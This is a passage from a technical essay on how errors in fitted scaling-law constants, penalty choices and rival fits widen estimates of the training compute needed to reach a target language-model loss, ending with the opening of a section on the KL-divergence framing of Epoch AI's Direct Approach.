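At a loss of 2.5, which is within the range covered by the smaller training runs used for the fit, the two sets of constants agree to within about 1%. At lower losses, the correction raises the compute estimate if the target is an absolute loss, but lowers it if the target is a set amount above the irreducible loss.

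The refit raised the floor by 0.124 nats and made the reducible loss fall faster with compute, and these changes have opposite effects on the compute required. For a target loss of 1.9, the higher floor cuts the reducible loss from 0.207 to 0.083, which alone multiplies the required compute by about 170. The steeper law needs less compute to reach any given reducible loss in this range, which divides the requirement by 8 and leaves the factor of 21. A target measured from the floor rises with it, so only the steeper law affects the required compute. For example, "floor + 0.1" is a loss of 1.793 under the published constants and 1.917 under the refitted ones.

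Updating an old estimate therefore requires knowing how its target was defined. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.9 was too low, while one for coming within 0.1 nats of the irreducible loss was too high.

Rounding alone has a smaller effect. With the rounded constants, the estimates for losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 are 1.1 × 10²³, 1.4 × 10²⁴ and 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 to 40% higher than with the unrounded ones. For a target of 1.9, rounding β raises the estimate by 65%, and rounding E and α offsets part of that increase. For the two targets measured from the loss floor, rounding raises the estimates by 60 to 80%.

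Goodness of fit is a poor guide to the error in the compute estimate. Restoring the missing digits accounts for seven eighths of the improvement in log-likelihood but changes the estimate for a loss of 1.9 by a factor of only 1.4. Running the optimizer to the end accounts for the remaining eighth and changes the estimate by a factor of 21.

### How compute responds to each constant

The formulas for N and D derived earlier give the logarithm of the required compute:

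ln C = ln 6 + (1/α) ln(A/(sr)) + (1/β) ln(B/((1 − s)r))

As before, r is the reducible loss and s the model term's share of it. Changing a constant also changes the best value of s. But s already minimizes C, so a small shift in s has almost no effect, and one can hold it fixed while differentiating. The change in ln C is then:

- −(1/α + 1/β) per unit of ln r
- (1/α + 1/β)/r per nat of E, because raising E lowers r by the same amount
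- 1/α per unit of ln A, and 1/β per unit of ln B
- −ln(N)/α per unit of α, and −ln(D)/β per unit of β

The last pair uses the identity ln(A/(sr)) = α ln N, where N is the optimal model size for the target loss. The derivative of the formula's second term with respect to α is −(1/α²) ln(A/(sr)), which this identity simplifies to −ln(N)/α.

With the refitted constants and a target of 1.9, the derivative for the loss floor E is 5.61/0.0828, or about 68 per nat, so an error of 0.01 nats in E changes the compute by a factor of about two. The derivative for α is −77, so raising α by 0.01 cuts the compute by more than half. The next table uses the formulas to show the effect of changing each constant by one standard error.

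| Constant | Standard error | Change in ln C | Compute changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.03 | 2.03 | 7.6 |
| A | 124.58 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| B | 1,293.23 | 1.70 | 5.5 |
| α | 0.02 | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| β | 0.02 | 1.62 | 5.1 |

For E, the linear formula is only a rough guide, because the derivative itself grows as r shrinks. The exact results of moving E by one standard error, with the other constants unchanged, are lopsided:

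| Target loss | E lower by 0.03 (FLOP) | E as refitted (FLOP) | E higher by 0.03 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| 1.9 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.85 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10³³ |

E is also the hardest constant to measure. As *Practical Scaling Laws* points out, only runs with a large model, a large dataset and a long training length contain much information about it, and these are the most expensive runs. The largest of Hoffmann's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the refitted law, the best loss at that budget is 2.22, still 0.4 nats above E.

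### Why the errors cannot simply be added

The errors in the fitted constants are correlated. The constants have to reproduce the same losses, so if one is off, others are off in a way that compensates within the ladder. Because of this correlation, neither adding the five changes in ln C nor adding their squares gives the right uncertainty. For a target of 1.9, the first method would give a factor of about 2,000 in either direction, and the second, which treats the changes as independent, would give a factor of 35.

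An exponent and its coefficient compensate for each other. Suppose the true α is 0.02 higher than the refit value. If nothing else changed, the predicted model term at 1 billion parameters would fall from 0.357 to 0.236 nats, and the law would clearly not fit the data. Raising A by 51% restores the prediction. With both changes, the compute for a target loss of 1.9 falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 4.7 when α changes alone. In general, if the fit is held fixed at a model size N₀ in the middle of the ladder, the derivative with respect to α shrinks from −ln(N)/α to −ln(N/N₀)/α, so the error depends on the target model's distance from the ladder, not its absolute size. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same behaviour for loss forecasts, where uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs and uncertainty about the floor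 is tied to the other constants.

Different fits can also attribute the same part of the loss to either the floor or the data term. The table breaks down the predicted loss for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is well inside the ladder. Its last row uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they kept the five outliers: E = 1.89, A = 463.3, B = 12,530, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452.

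| Constants | Floor | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss | Compute for a target of 1.9 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Refitted, outliers kept | 1.89 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 2.53 | about 2 × 10²⁹ |

All three fits predict the same loss, but they differ in how much of it more data could remove. A larger β makes the data term fall faster, and a higher loss floor, E, offsets that drop. This is why E and β rose together in the refit.

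Including five of the 245 runs, all too short to be of practical interest, raises the compute estimate for a loss of 1.9 by a factor of about 10,000. The figure in the last row is very rough because the paper gives this fit's loss floor to only two decimals, and the target is 0.01 above it. The paper's table also lists β/(α + β) as 0.512 for this fit, but its exponents give 0.567. Leaving out the five runs is reasonable because the law fits them badly and nobody would train a large model that way. But it is a judgement, and the main fit's bootstrap errors do not reflect it.

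Errors in the input can also change several constants at once. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* notes that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper are ambiguous. Calculating them from the listed architectures with a standard formula gives results up to 15.2% different from the reported counts, yet the fitted constants barely change. If every count is wrong by the same percentage, A absorbs the error. An error of a fixed number of parameters affects the fit more, because it distorts small models more than large ones. In the paper's tests, as the shift applied to every count went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897. The extremes are unrealistic, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, but leaving embeddings out of the count is an error of this general kind.

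How much the errors offset each other depends on the design of the ladder. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, study ladders in which every run has the same ratio k of tokens to parameters. Along such a line, D = kN, and if the two exponents are equal the law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. For example, with both exponents at 0.35 and k = 20 tokens per parameter, the pairs A = 500, B = 1,000 and A = 675, B = 500 predict the same loss for every run in the ladder. But they imply different optimal ratios of tokens to parameters, and the minimum compute for any target is three times as large with the first pair as with the second. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but it makes an estimate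 of the minimum compute arbitrary.

If the exponents differ slightly, the runs can in principle separate A from B, but only weakly. Kricheli and colleagues prove that a standard measure of this weakness, the condition number, grows as 1/(α − β)² as the exponents approach each other, and the gap is only 0.018 in the refitted law. They trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters and found that ladders with well-spread ratios predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published ladders they checked, 13 failed their test for sufficient spread. Hoffmann's ladder passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so the uncertainty in its constants comes more from the distance to the floor than from difficulty separating A from B.

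An error in E also has less effect when the other constants adjust. In the law with compute as its only variable, one can raise E by 0.03 and choose the coefficient and exponent to keep the loss and its slope unchanged at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, near the middle of the ladder. Reaching a loss of 1.9 then takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of 2.6 × 10²⁶ with the other constants fixed. Lowering E by 0.03 in the same way gives 7.3 × 10²⁴ instead of 3.7 × 10²⁴. The adjustment roughly halves the error in each direction, but a change of one standard error in E still changes the answer by a factor of three to five.

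A sound way to combine the errors is to invert the law separately for each bootstrap refit, using the constants fitted together in that refit, and report the spread of the results. The median is a better summary than the mean. If the bootstrap values of E, the loss floor, are roughly normal, about one in seven is above 1.85. Those refits make a target loss of 1.85 unreachable, so the mean compute is infinite.

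Even this spread can be too narrow. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, the bootstrap started every refit from the best fit, so it explored only nearby fits. A separate search from 400 new starting points found a long, nearly flat ridge along which the coefficients and exponents can change together while the fit barely worsens. Besiroglu and colleagues also ran their bootstrap without the grid of starting points, so their standard errors may be too small for the same reason. *Ambiguous Fits* shows that such ambiguity can remain even when the optimizer finds the best fit.

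### A refit with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that theory can supply the exponents, which would remove much of this uncertainty. In their account, data and architecture change only the coefficients. The loss from incomplete training falls as the inverse cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. The loss from limited size has two parts, one inversely proportional to the model's width and the other to its depth. Since the number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth, both parts fall as the inverse cube root of N when width and depth grow in proportion.

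They fitted this law to the same reconstructed Chinchilla runs, leaving out the ten with the least data:

L = 1.762 + 374/N^(1/3) + 1,076/D^(1/3)

With equal exponents, the best split leaves half of the reducible loss to each term, and the inversion is simple:

C = (1,710/(L − 1.762))⁶

For a target loss of 1.9, this gives 159 billion parameters, 3.8 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 24 tokens per parameter. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, compared with 49 times under the refitted constants and 88 times under the published ones.

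Liu and Gore also fitted a version with separate terms for width and depth. Its floor is 1.785, and its coefficient is 1,605 instead of 1,710. The table compares both versions with the earlier constants.

| Target loss | Published, unrounded | Refitted | Fixed exponents | Fixed exponents, width and depth separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 1.9 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
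| 1.8 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | unreachable | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Floor + 0.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Floor + 0.01 | 3.1 × 10³² | 3.0 × 10³⁰ | 2.5 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10³¹ |

The new estimates fall between the two older ones wherever all are finite, except at a target loss of 1.8, where they are much higher than the estimate from the published constants. The stated errors are only 0.003 for the first floor and 0.006 for the second, but they assume that the exponents are exactly right. The two floors come from the same 235 runs and the same theory, yet they differ by 0.023, several times the stated errors. That difference changes the estimated compute for a target of 1.8 by a factor of 180. The procedure also favours small stated errors, because Liu and Gore chose how many runs to leave out by minimizing the average standard error.

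The evidence for the exponents is mixed. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary, the Chinchilla runs gave 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, close to one third, but 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, about two standard errors below the predicted value of 1. The Farseer runs gave 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size, three standard errors below one third. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis and acknowledge the rival view that the exponents come from the statistics of the training text and would change with it.

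A refit that assumes no formula gives some indication of the slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted a small neural network to the reconstructed runs and read the best allocation from it. The network's mean squared error on held-out runs was nearly half that of the Chinchilla formula, though part of the gain may come from the five outliers among the 245 runs. The reducible loss fell as compute to the power 0.16. This is closer to the 0.155 implied by the published constants than to the 0.178 implied by the refitted ones, while the fixed exponents imply 0.167. But a neural network has no built-in floor on the loss and is of little use outside the range of its data.

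The fitted floor remains unreliable even when the exponents are taken from theory. On the Farseer runs, Liu and Gore found a floor of 1.542 with a stated error of 0.005, while the two fits in *Skaling* had floors of 0.45 and 0.03. The choice of runs probably explains part of the gap, since Liu and Gore dropped the 80 runs with the highest losses and the *Skaling* fits held out the larger runs. Under Liu and Gore's fixed-exponent law, no amount of compute is enough to reach a loss of 1.5 on that text, but both *Skaling* fits give a finite amount.

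## Rival fits to the same runs, and tests on larger runs

Even with a perfect optimizer, several sets of constants fit a scaling ladder about equally well. They give similar losses for the runs in the ladder and for somewhat larger runs, but the compute they imply for a low target loss can differ by more than a hundredfold.

### A higher floor with a steeper slope

Suppose a developer has well-planned runs between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP and fits the law with compute as its only variable. Two candidates, with C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, are:

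- Fit A: L = 1.80 + 0.700/C^0.180
- Fit B: L = 1.65 + 0.855/C^0.149

Fit A has the higher floor, and its reducible loss falls faster.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss under fit A | Loss under fit B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.859 | 2.855 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.661 | 2.665 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.500 | 2.505 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.369 | 2.370 |
| 10²¹ | 2.262 | 2.257 |

The two never differ by more than 0.006 nats, which is less than the scatter in real runs. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the scatter in several published ladders and chose noise levels of 0.01 to 0.05 nats to match it. Averaging over many runs reduces random noise, but not an error that all the small runs share, such as poor tuning.

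Inverting the two fits gives very different answers for distant targets:

| Target loss | Fit A (FLOP) | Fit B (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²² | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.0 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 13 |
| 1.85 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 136 |
| 1.8 | unreachable | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | |

The reason is that the floor depends on how much the curve bends. If r is the reducible loss and g the exponent, the loss falls by m = gr per unit of ln C, and the curvature is k = g²r. Dividing m² by k gives r, so

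E = L − m²/k

At 10²⁰ FLOP the two fits have nearly the same steepness (0.126 and 0.127), but fit A's curvature is 0.0227 and fit B's is 0.0190. This 16% difference in curvature changes the floor by 0.15 nats. Over the whole ladder, the middle of the curve lies below a straight line between its ends by 0.061 nats in fit A and 0.051 nats in fit B. To choose between the fits, the developer has to measure this gap of about 0.06 nats with an error below 0.01 nats.

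The bend grows with the square of the ladder's width on a logarithmic scale. If the ladder covered a tenfold range of compute instead of a hundredfold range, the bends would be 0.015 and 0.013 nats, and the difference between them would be about a quarter as large. Setting the floor to zero doesn't solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half its correct value.

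The Chinchilla law has two such curves, one in model size and one in data, with a common floor. The runs must show the bend in both and also separate the two terms. For the second task, Kricheli and colleagues derive a test that a developer can apply before training anything. Take each planned ratio k of tokens to parameters, raise it to the power −β (with β from earlier studies), and calculate the variance of the results. This should be at least

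(1 + average of k^(−2β))²/100

With β = 0.28, a ladder at 20 and 200 tokens per parameter reaches 84% of the threshold, while one at 10 and 200 exceeds it by 64%. Low ratios help most because k^(−β) changes fastest there. The ladder for the OLMo models, with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200, reaches 47% of the threshold. Kricheli and colleagues say that most ladders that fail the test still give a usable fit, but only weakly determine the split between model and data. Passing the test does not determine the floor either.

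### Equally good fits on real ladders

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when many different models describe the same data about equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* measures this effect on four real ladders. Two consist of points read from charts in the Chinchilla paper (123 runs) and the Llama 3 paper (133 runs). The other two come from Apple (149 runs) and Delphi, an open set of models (81 runs).

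For each ladder, the researchers fitted the five-constant law in the standard way, starting L-BFGS from 3,125 points, and recorded the fitting loss (the average Huber penalty). They then searched for the sets of constants that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, without exceeding that fitting loss. All predictions assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The two extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same target loss, depending on the ladder.

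These factors could be too small, because the search for extreme fits was local and may have missed more extreme ones. They also include some avoidable error, because the standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and a poor standard fit allows worse-fitting rivals to qualify. A finer grid of starting points generally narrowed the range, but not always. On Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

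### Searching every set of constants

Trying more starting points can't show that no better fit exists. *Ambiguous Fits* replaces the usual search with branch and bound, which can rule out whole regions of constants at once. It works as follows:

1. Rewrite each term of the law. For model size, replace A with the size of the term at the smallest model in the ladder, and α with e^(−α). Do the same for data. Raising any of the five new constants now raises the predicted loss of every run or leaves it unchanged.
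2. Take a "box", meaning a range for each constant. Because of step 1, setting all five to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and setting them to their highest values gives the highest.
3. Compare these limits with the measured losses. If a run had a loss of 2.50 and the box allows only 2.55 to 2.70, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 0.05. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
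4. Split the most promising box in half along its widest side and calculate the bound for each half. Discard any box whose bound is worse than the best fit found so far.
5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound that remains. No fit in the original box can then be better by more than the tolerance.

A second search finds the prediction envelope, which is the range of losses that nearly optimal fits predict for a larger run. It starts with the boxes that could give the highest predicted loss for that run, discards any that cannot contain a nearly optimal fit, and splits the rest. When the next box contains only nearly optimal fits, its highest prediction is the top of the envelope. A similar search that starts from the lowest possible predictions finds the bottom, and repeating both searches at many scales gives a band of predicted losses.

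To turn the band into a range of compute, a planner reads it horizontally at the target loss. The lower edge of the band reaches the target at the least compute that any good fit predicts, and the upper edge reaches it at the most. If the upper edge levels off above the target, the range has no upper limit.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of constants. For a law with three constants, each edge of the envelope took less than a minute to compute at each scale. For five constants at the tolerances needed, the calculation exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so they used local search on the real ladders.

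The researchers demonstrated the full method on ten artificial data points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. Two fits had fitting losses within 1% of the lowest possible, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the training range. This example is less typical than the real ladders because the researchers designed the data to be ambiguous. They generated the data from a power law whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along, added 2% noise, and fitted a law with a floor but no break.

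The envelope covers only fits of the chosen formula, which was wrong in this example. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP the envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. The residuals would have been a warning, since a fitting loss of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an average miss of about 6%, three times the noise. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends checking residuals for trends before using a fit to allocate a larger budget.

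The tolerance is also a matter of judgement, because a 1% difference in fitting loss has no fixed statistical meaning. The method treats the measured losses as exact, although repeating the runs with new random seeds would change them. The envelope therefore covers only the part of the uncertainty that comes from choosing among near-optimal fits.

### Bias from the fitting method

Czech and colleagues show that Hoffmann's parabola method, often called the IsoFLOP method, gives a biased estimate of the best model size N even with noise-free data. At a fixed budget, the loss falls as N^(−α) on one side of the optimum and rises as N^β on the other. Unless α and β are equal, the curve is lopsided and the parabola's lowest point misses the true optimum.

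The size of this error depends on the exponents and the range of model sizes, but not on the budget. Every estimate is therefore off by the same factor, and the exponent relating the best model size to the budget is still correct. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the estimated best number of tokens is 0.3% too low if the model sizes range from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% too low if they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. With exponents of about 0.46 and 0.15, the wider range gives an error of 23%. If the sampled model sizes drift away from the optimum as budgets grow, the exponent is also distorted.

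To measure the wasted compute, Czech and colleagues calculated the loss a model would reach with the biased allocation, then inverted the scaling law to find the least compute needed for that loss. On data read from the Llama 3 charts, the parabola method recommended about 60% too many tokens, which wasted 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough compute to train Chinchilla about four times, but as an error in a compute estimate it is much smaller than the factors of 14 to 146 above.

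Their remedy, variable projection, searches only over the exponents α and β. Once these are fixed, the law is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three exactly. In one example, this reduced the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions of the search from about 3.5 × 10¹¹ to 11. In simulations with noise and badly placed runs, the method's largest error in the exponent for model size was 34%, compared with 44% for Hoffmann's direct fit and 716% for the parabola method.

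Variable projection finds the best fit more reliably, but it doesn't show how many other fits are nearly as good. It also requires minimizing squared errors in the loss itself. *Ambiguous Fits* reports, as an informal observation, that minimizing errors in the logarithm of the loss leads to better extrapolation.

This choice of penalty can matter more than the choice of optimizer. Czech and colleagues used different penalties to fit the Chinchilla law to the same 217 reconstructed runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. The table shows three of their fits, inverted to give the compute needed for a target loss.

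| Penalty | Floor | Compute for 2.2 (FLOP) | Compute for 2.0 (FLOP) | Compute for 1.9 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | 1.827 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Squared error in log loss | 1.893 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| Squared error in loss | 1.905 | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | unreachable |

The squared penalties are more sensitive to outliers, and their constants resemble those that Besiroglu's team obtained when it kept five outliers, so the same few runs are probably responsible. The three fits still agree to within 30% for a target loss of 2.2, just beyond the range of the runs.

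### Errors in the small runs

Including the smallest models widens the range of sizes and shows the bend better, but these models are the easiest to train badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the researchers tried only 4 settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

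Lourie and colleagues compare the spread of such errors to a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes. If the floor is known, ln r is a linear function of u = ln C. An error at scale u_j then changes the forecast at the target scale u* by the error times

1/n + (u_j − ū)(u* − ū)/Σ(u_i − ū)²

where n is the number of scales and ū is their average. The next table applies this standard formula to a ladder with four scales and a target of 10²⁴ FLOP.

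| Scale of the run (FLOP) | Change in the forecast if r is measured 1% too high |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | −1.1% |
| 10¹⁹ | −0.2% |
| 10²⁰ | +0.7% |
| 10²¹ | +1.6% |

Errors in the smallest and largest runs of the ladder matter most, and errors in the same direction have opposite effects on the forecast. Poor tuning can only raise the loss, and it mostly affects small models, so it makes the line too steep and the forecast too optimistic. If the reducible loss of the smallest run is 5% too high, the forecast is about 5% too low. A planner using the compute exponent of the refitted Chinchilla law would then underestimate the compute for a target near the forecast scale by about a quarter.

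Lourie and colleagues turn this into a plan for dividing a tuning budget. They expect the error after M random trials at one scale to be proportional to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings that affect the loss. In their larger models γ fell to about one, so doubling the trials would cut the error by 75%, compared with about 30% if γ were four. The plan puts the most effort where trials take little compute or where an error would do the most damage, but they have not yet tried it in practice.

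Good tuning still does not determine the floor. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs each, with models of up to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. The way the floors were fitted also changed the result of a comparison between two places to put the normalization layers, which keep a transformer's internal signals at a steady size. The older design eventually overtook the newer one when each had its own fitted floor, but the newer design stayed ahead when both had a common floor.

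Leaving the largest runs out of the fit makes forecasts worse. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for a later stage of training, lets readers remove these runs and see the predictions for still larger ones get worse. Adding smaller runs is not always safe either, since it shifted the floor in tests by Porian's team. A planner can check how much this matters by refitting the law without the smallest runs, then without the largest, and comparing the estimates.

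### Forecasts tested on larger runs

The best evidence for a scaling law is a correct forecast for a run that was not used in the fit. OpenAI reported such a forecast for GPT-4 in 2023. It fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the curve closely matched GPT-4's final loss on the company's code. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, so outsiders cannot calculate the forecast's error in FLOP.

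Meta planned Llama 3 405B in 2024 using runs of up to 10²² FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the final compute budget. It also forecast the model's score on a science exam and found the forecast only slightly too low. This tested a prediction of capability rather than of the compute needed to reach a target loss. Czech and colleagues later found a bias in the token count. The bias did not show up in the exam forecast because a wrong allocation near the optimum barely changes the result.

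The Delphi forecast is easier to evaluate because the team registered it in advance. Marin, the open project behind Delphi, reports in its description of one model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, that the law predicted the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run to within 0.2%. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 300 times as much compute as the runs behind the forecast.

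Delphi is also one of the four ladders in *Ambiguous Fits*, where equally good fits extrapolated about as far give compute estimates that differ at least 14-fold. The team's forecast was still right, but the small runs alone did not rule out very different forecasts. If Delphi's curve has the shape of the refitted Chinchilla law, a 14-fold difference in compute at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to a difference of about 5% in loss. A single large run with loss measured to 0.2% would therefore rule out most of the rival fits, and anyone extrapolating further should include that run in the fit.

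Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) tested a scaling law outside language in *Predict before you train*. Their models classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error in the predicted loss was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%.

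All five models processed about the same amount of data, so their compute is proportional to their size. The law's error can therefore also be measured in compute. The last column gives the model size at which the law predicts each measured loss, with the data held fixed, as a multiple of the true size.

| Parameters | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error in loss | Estimated compute relative to actual |
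|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% | 0.63 |
| 35 million | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% | 1.36 |
| 67 million | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% | 1.04 |
| 126 million | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% | 0.98 |
| 397 million | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% | 0.74 |

Loss errors of well under 1% become compute errors of up to 37%. The compute estimates are still good by the standards of this subject. But predicting the loss "within one percent" is easier than it sounds, because the measured loss fell by only 3.5% while compute rose 24-fold. A prediction of no improvement after the first of the five models would have been wrong by less than 4%. At the largest model, a 1% error in the loss would have made the compute estimate wrong by a factor of more than three.

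The accurate forecasts did not determine the loss floor either. Uslu and colleagues found that any floor from 0 to about 0.2 fits their runs about equally well. They suggest using the law to convert a physics performance goal into a compute budget. That is reasonable near the range they tested, but the law can't establish whether a loss of 0.15 is possible.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026), from a European project to build open language models, fitted laws for the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the parameters). It tested them on a model with 1.7 billion parameters that was kept out of the fit. The average error was 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Part of this error is noise in locating the best settings on a coarse grid. Against optima from a smoothed loss surface,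 the errors were 28% and 10%.

Such laws matter here because a large run reaches its forecast loss only if its settings are about as good as those in the ladder. Ajroldi and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate at the end of each run improved the loss by an amount that varied with model size, data, learning rate and batch size. This phase took about 79% of their compute, and a popular shortcut is to skip it in the ladder and subtract a constant from the losses instead. Because the improvement varies, a constant correction would change the shape of the fitted curve, and with it the compute estimate.

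### From an error in loss to an error in compute

For a law with compute as its only variable, a small relative error in the loss is multiplied by

L/(gr)

to give the relative error in compute. The exponent g is 0.178 in the refitted Chinchilla law. At a target loss of 1.9, r is 0.083 and the multiplier is about 129. For errors as large as 1%, the exact inversion is more reliable than this formula. If the true losses are 1% higher than the law predicts, reaching 1.9 takes 4.3 times the estimated compute. If they are 1% lower, it takes a little less than a third of it.

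The next table shows how much more compute each target needs if the true losses are higher than the forecasts.

| Target loss | Estimated compute (FLOP) | True loss 0.2% higher | True loss 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.04 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.2 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.07 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.0 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.13 times | 1.9 times |
| 1.9 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.30 times | 4.3 times |
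| 1.85 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 times | 105 times |

Loss hardly changes with compute near the floor, so a law can keep predicting the loss of larger runs accurately while its compute estimates get worse. Tests on held-out runs would be more useful to planners if researchers used the law to estimate compute from the measured loss and reported the error in that estimate, as in the table for the particle-physics models.

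### Reporting an estimate

A compute estimate should come with an interval that accounts for more than random noise. The planner can recompute the estimate using bootstrap samples, near-optimal rival fits, more than one penalty and formula, and data with the smallest or largest runs left out. If the target is unreachable under some reasonable fits, the interval has no upper end, and the planner should report that instead of quoting only the fits that give a finite estimate.

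Anyone reporting the estimate should also state how far it extrapolates, as a multiple of the largest run in the ladder, and how well the law predicted any held-out run. They should also describe the architecture, data, tokenizer, optimizer and schedule, the method of counting parameters, and the text used to measure the loss. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the estimate applies to another developer's model.

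For the Chinchilla runs, the estimated compute for a target loss of 2.2 would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The fits with fixed exponents, the refitted constants and the three penalties all give estimates between 3.5 × 10²¹ and 5.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than twice the largest of Hoffmann's nine compute budgets. For a target of 1.9, the central estimate would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7,000 times that budget. The interval would start near 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and have no upper limit.

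## The compute needed for text that a judge cannot tell from human writing

Barnett and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not reliably tell from a person's. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls the method the Direct Approach. It starts from the amount of text the expert may read, converts that into a target loss, and inverts the Chinchilla law to find the compute needed to reach it. With inputs from the middle of the report's ranges, this gives about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the published constants and about 3 × 10³² with the refitted ones. The range around each figure is very wide, largely because one input, the skill of human judges, is a guess.

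### Reducible loss as a distance from human text

Let p be the true probabilities with which people write each next token, and q the model's probabilities. The model's cross-entropy loss on human text splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of human text, which no model can remove. The other part is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

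This is the average, over human-written text, of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier three-colour language, suppose people write red 80% of the time and green and blue 10% each, while a model gives each colour a probability of 1/3. The entropy is 0.639 nats, the model's loss is 1.099 nats, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.460 nats.

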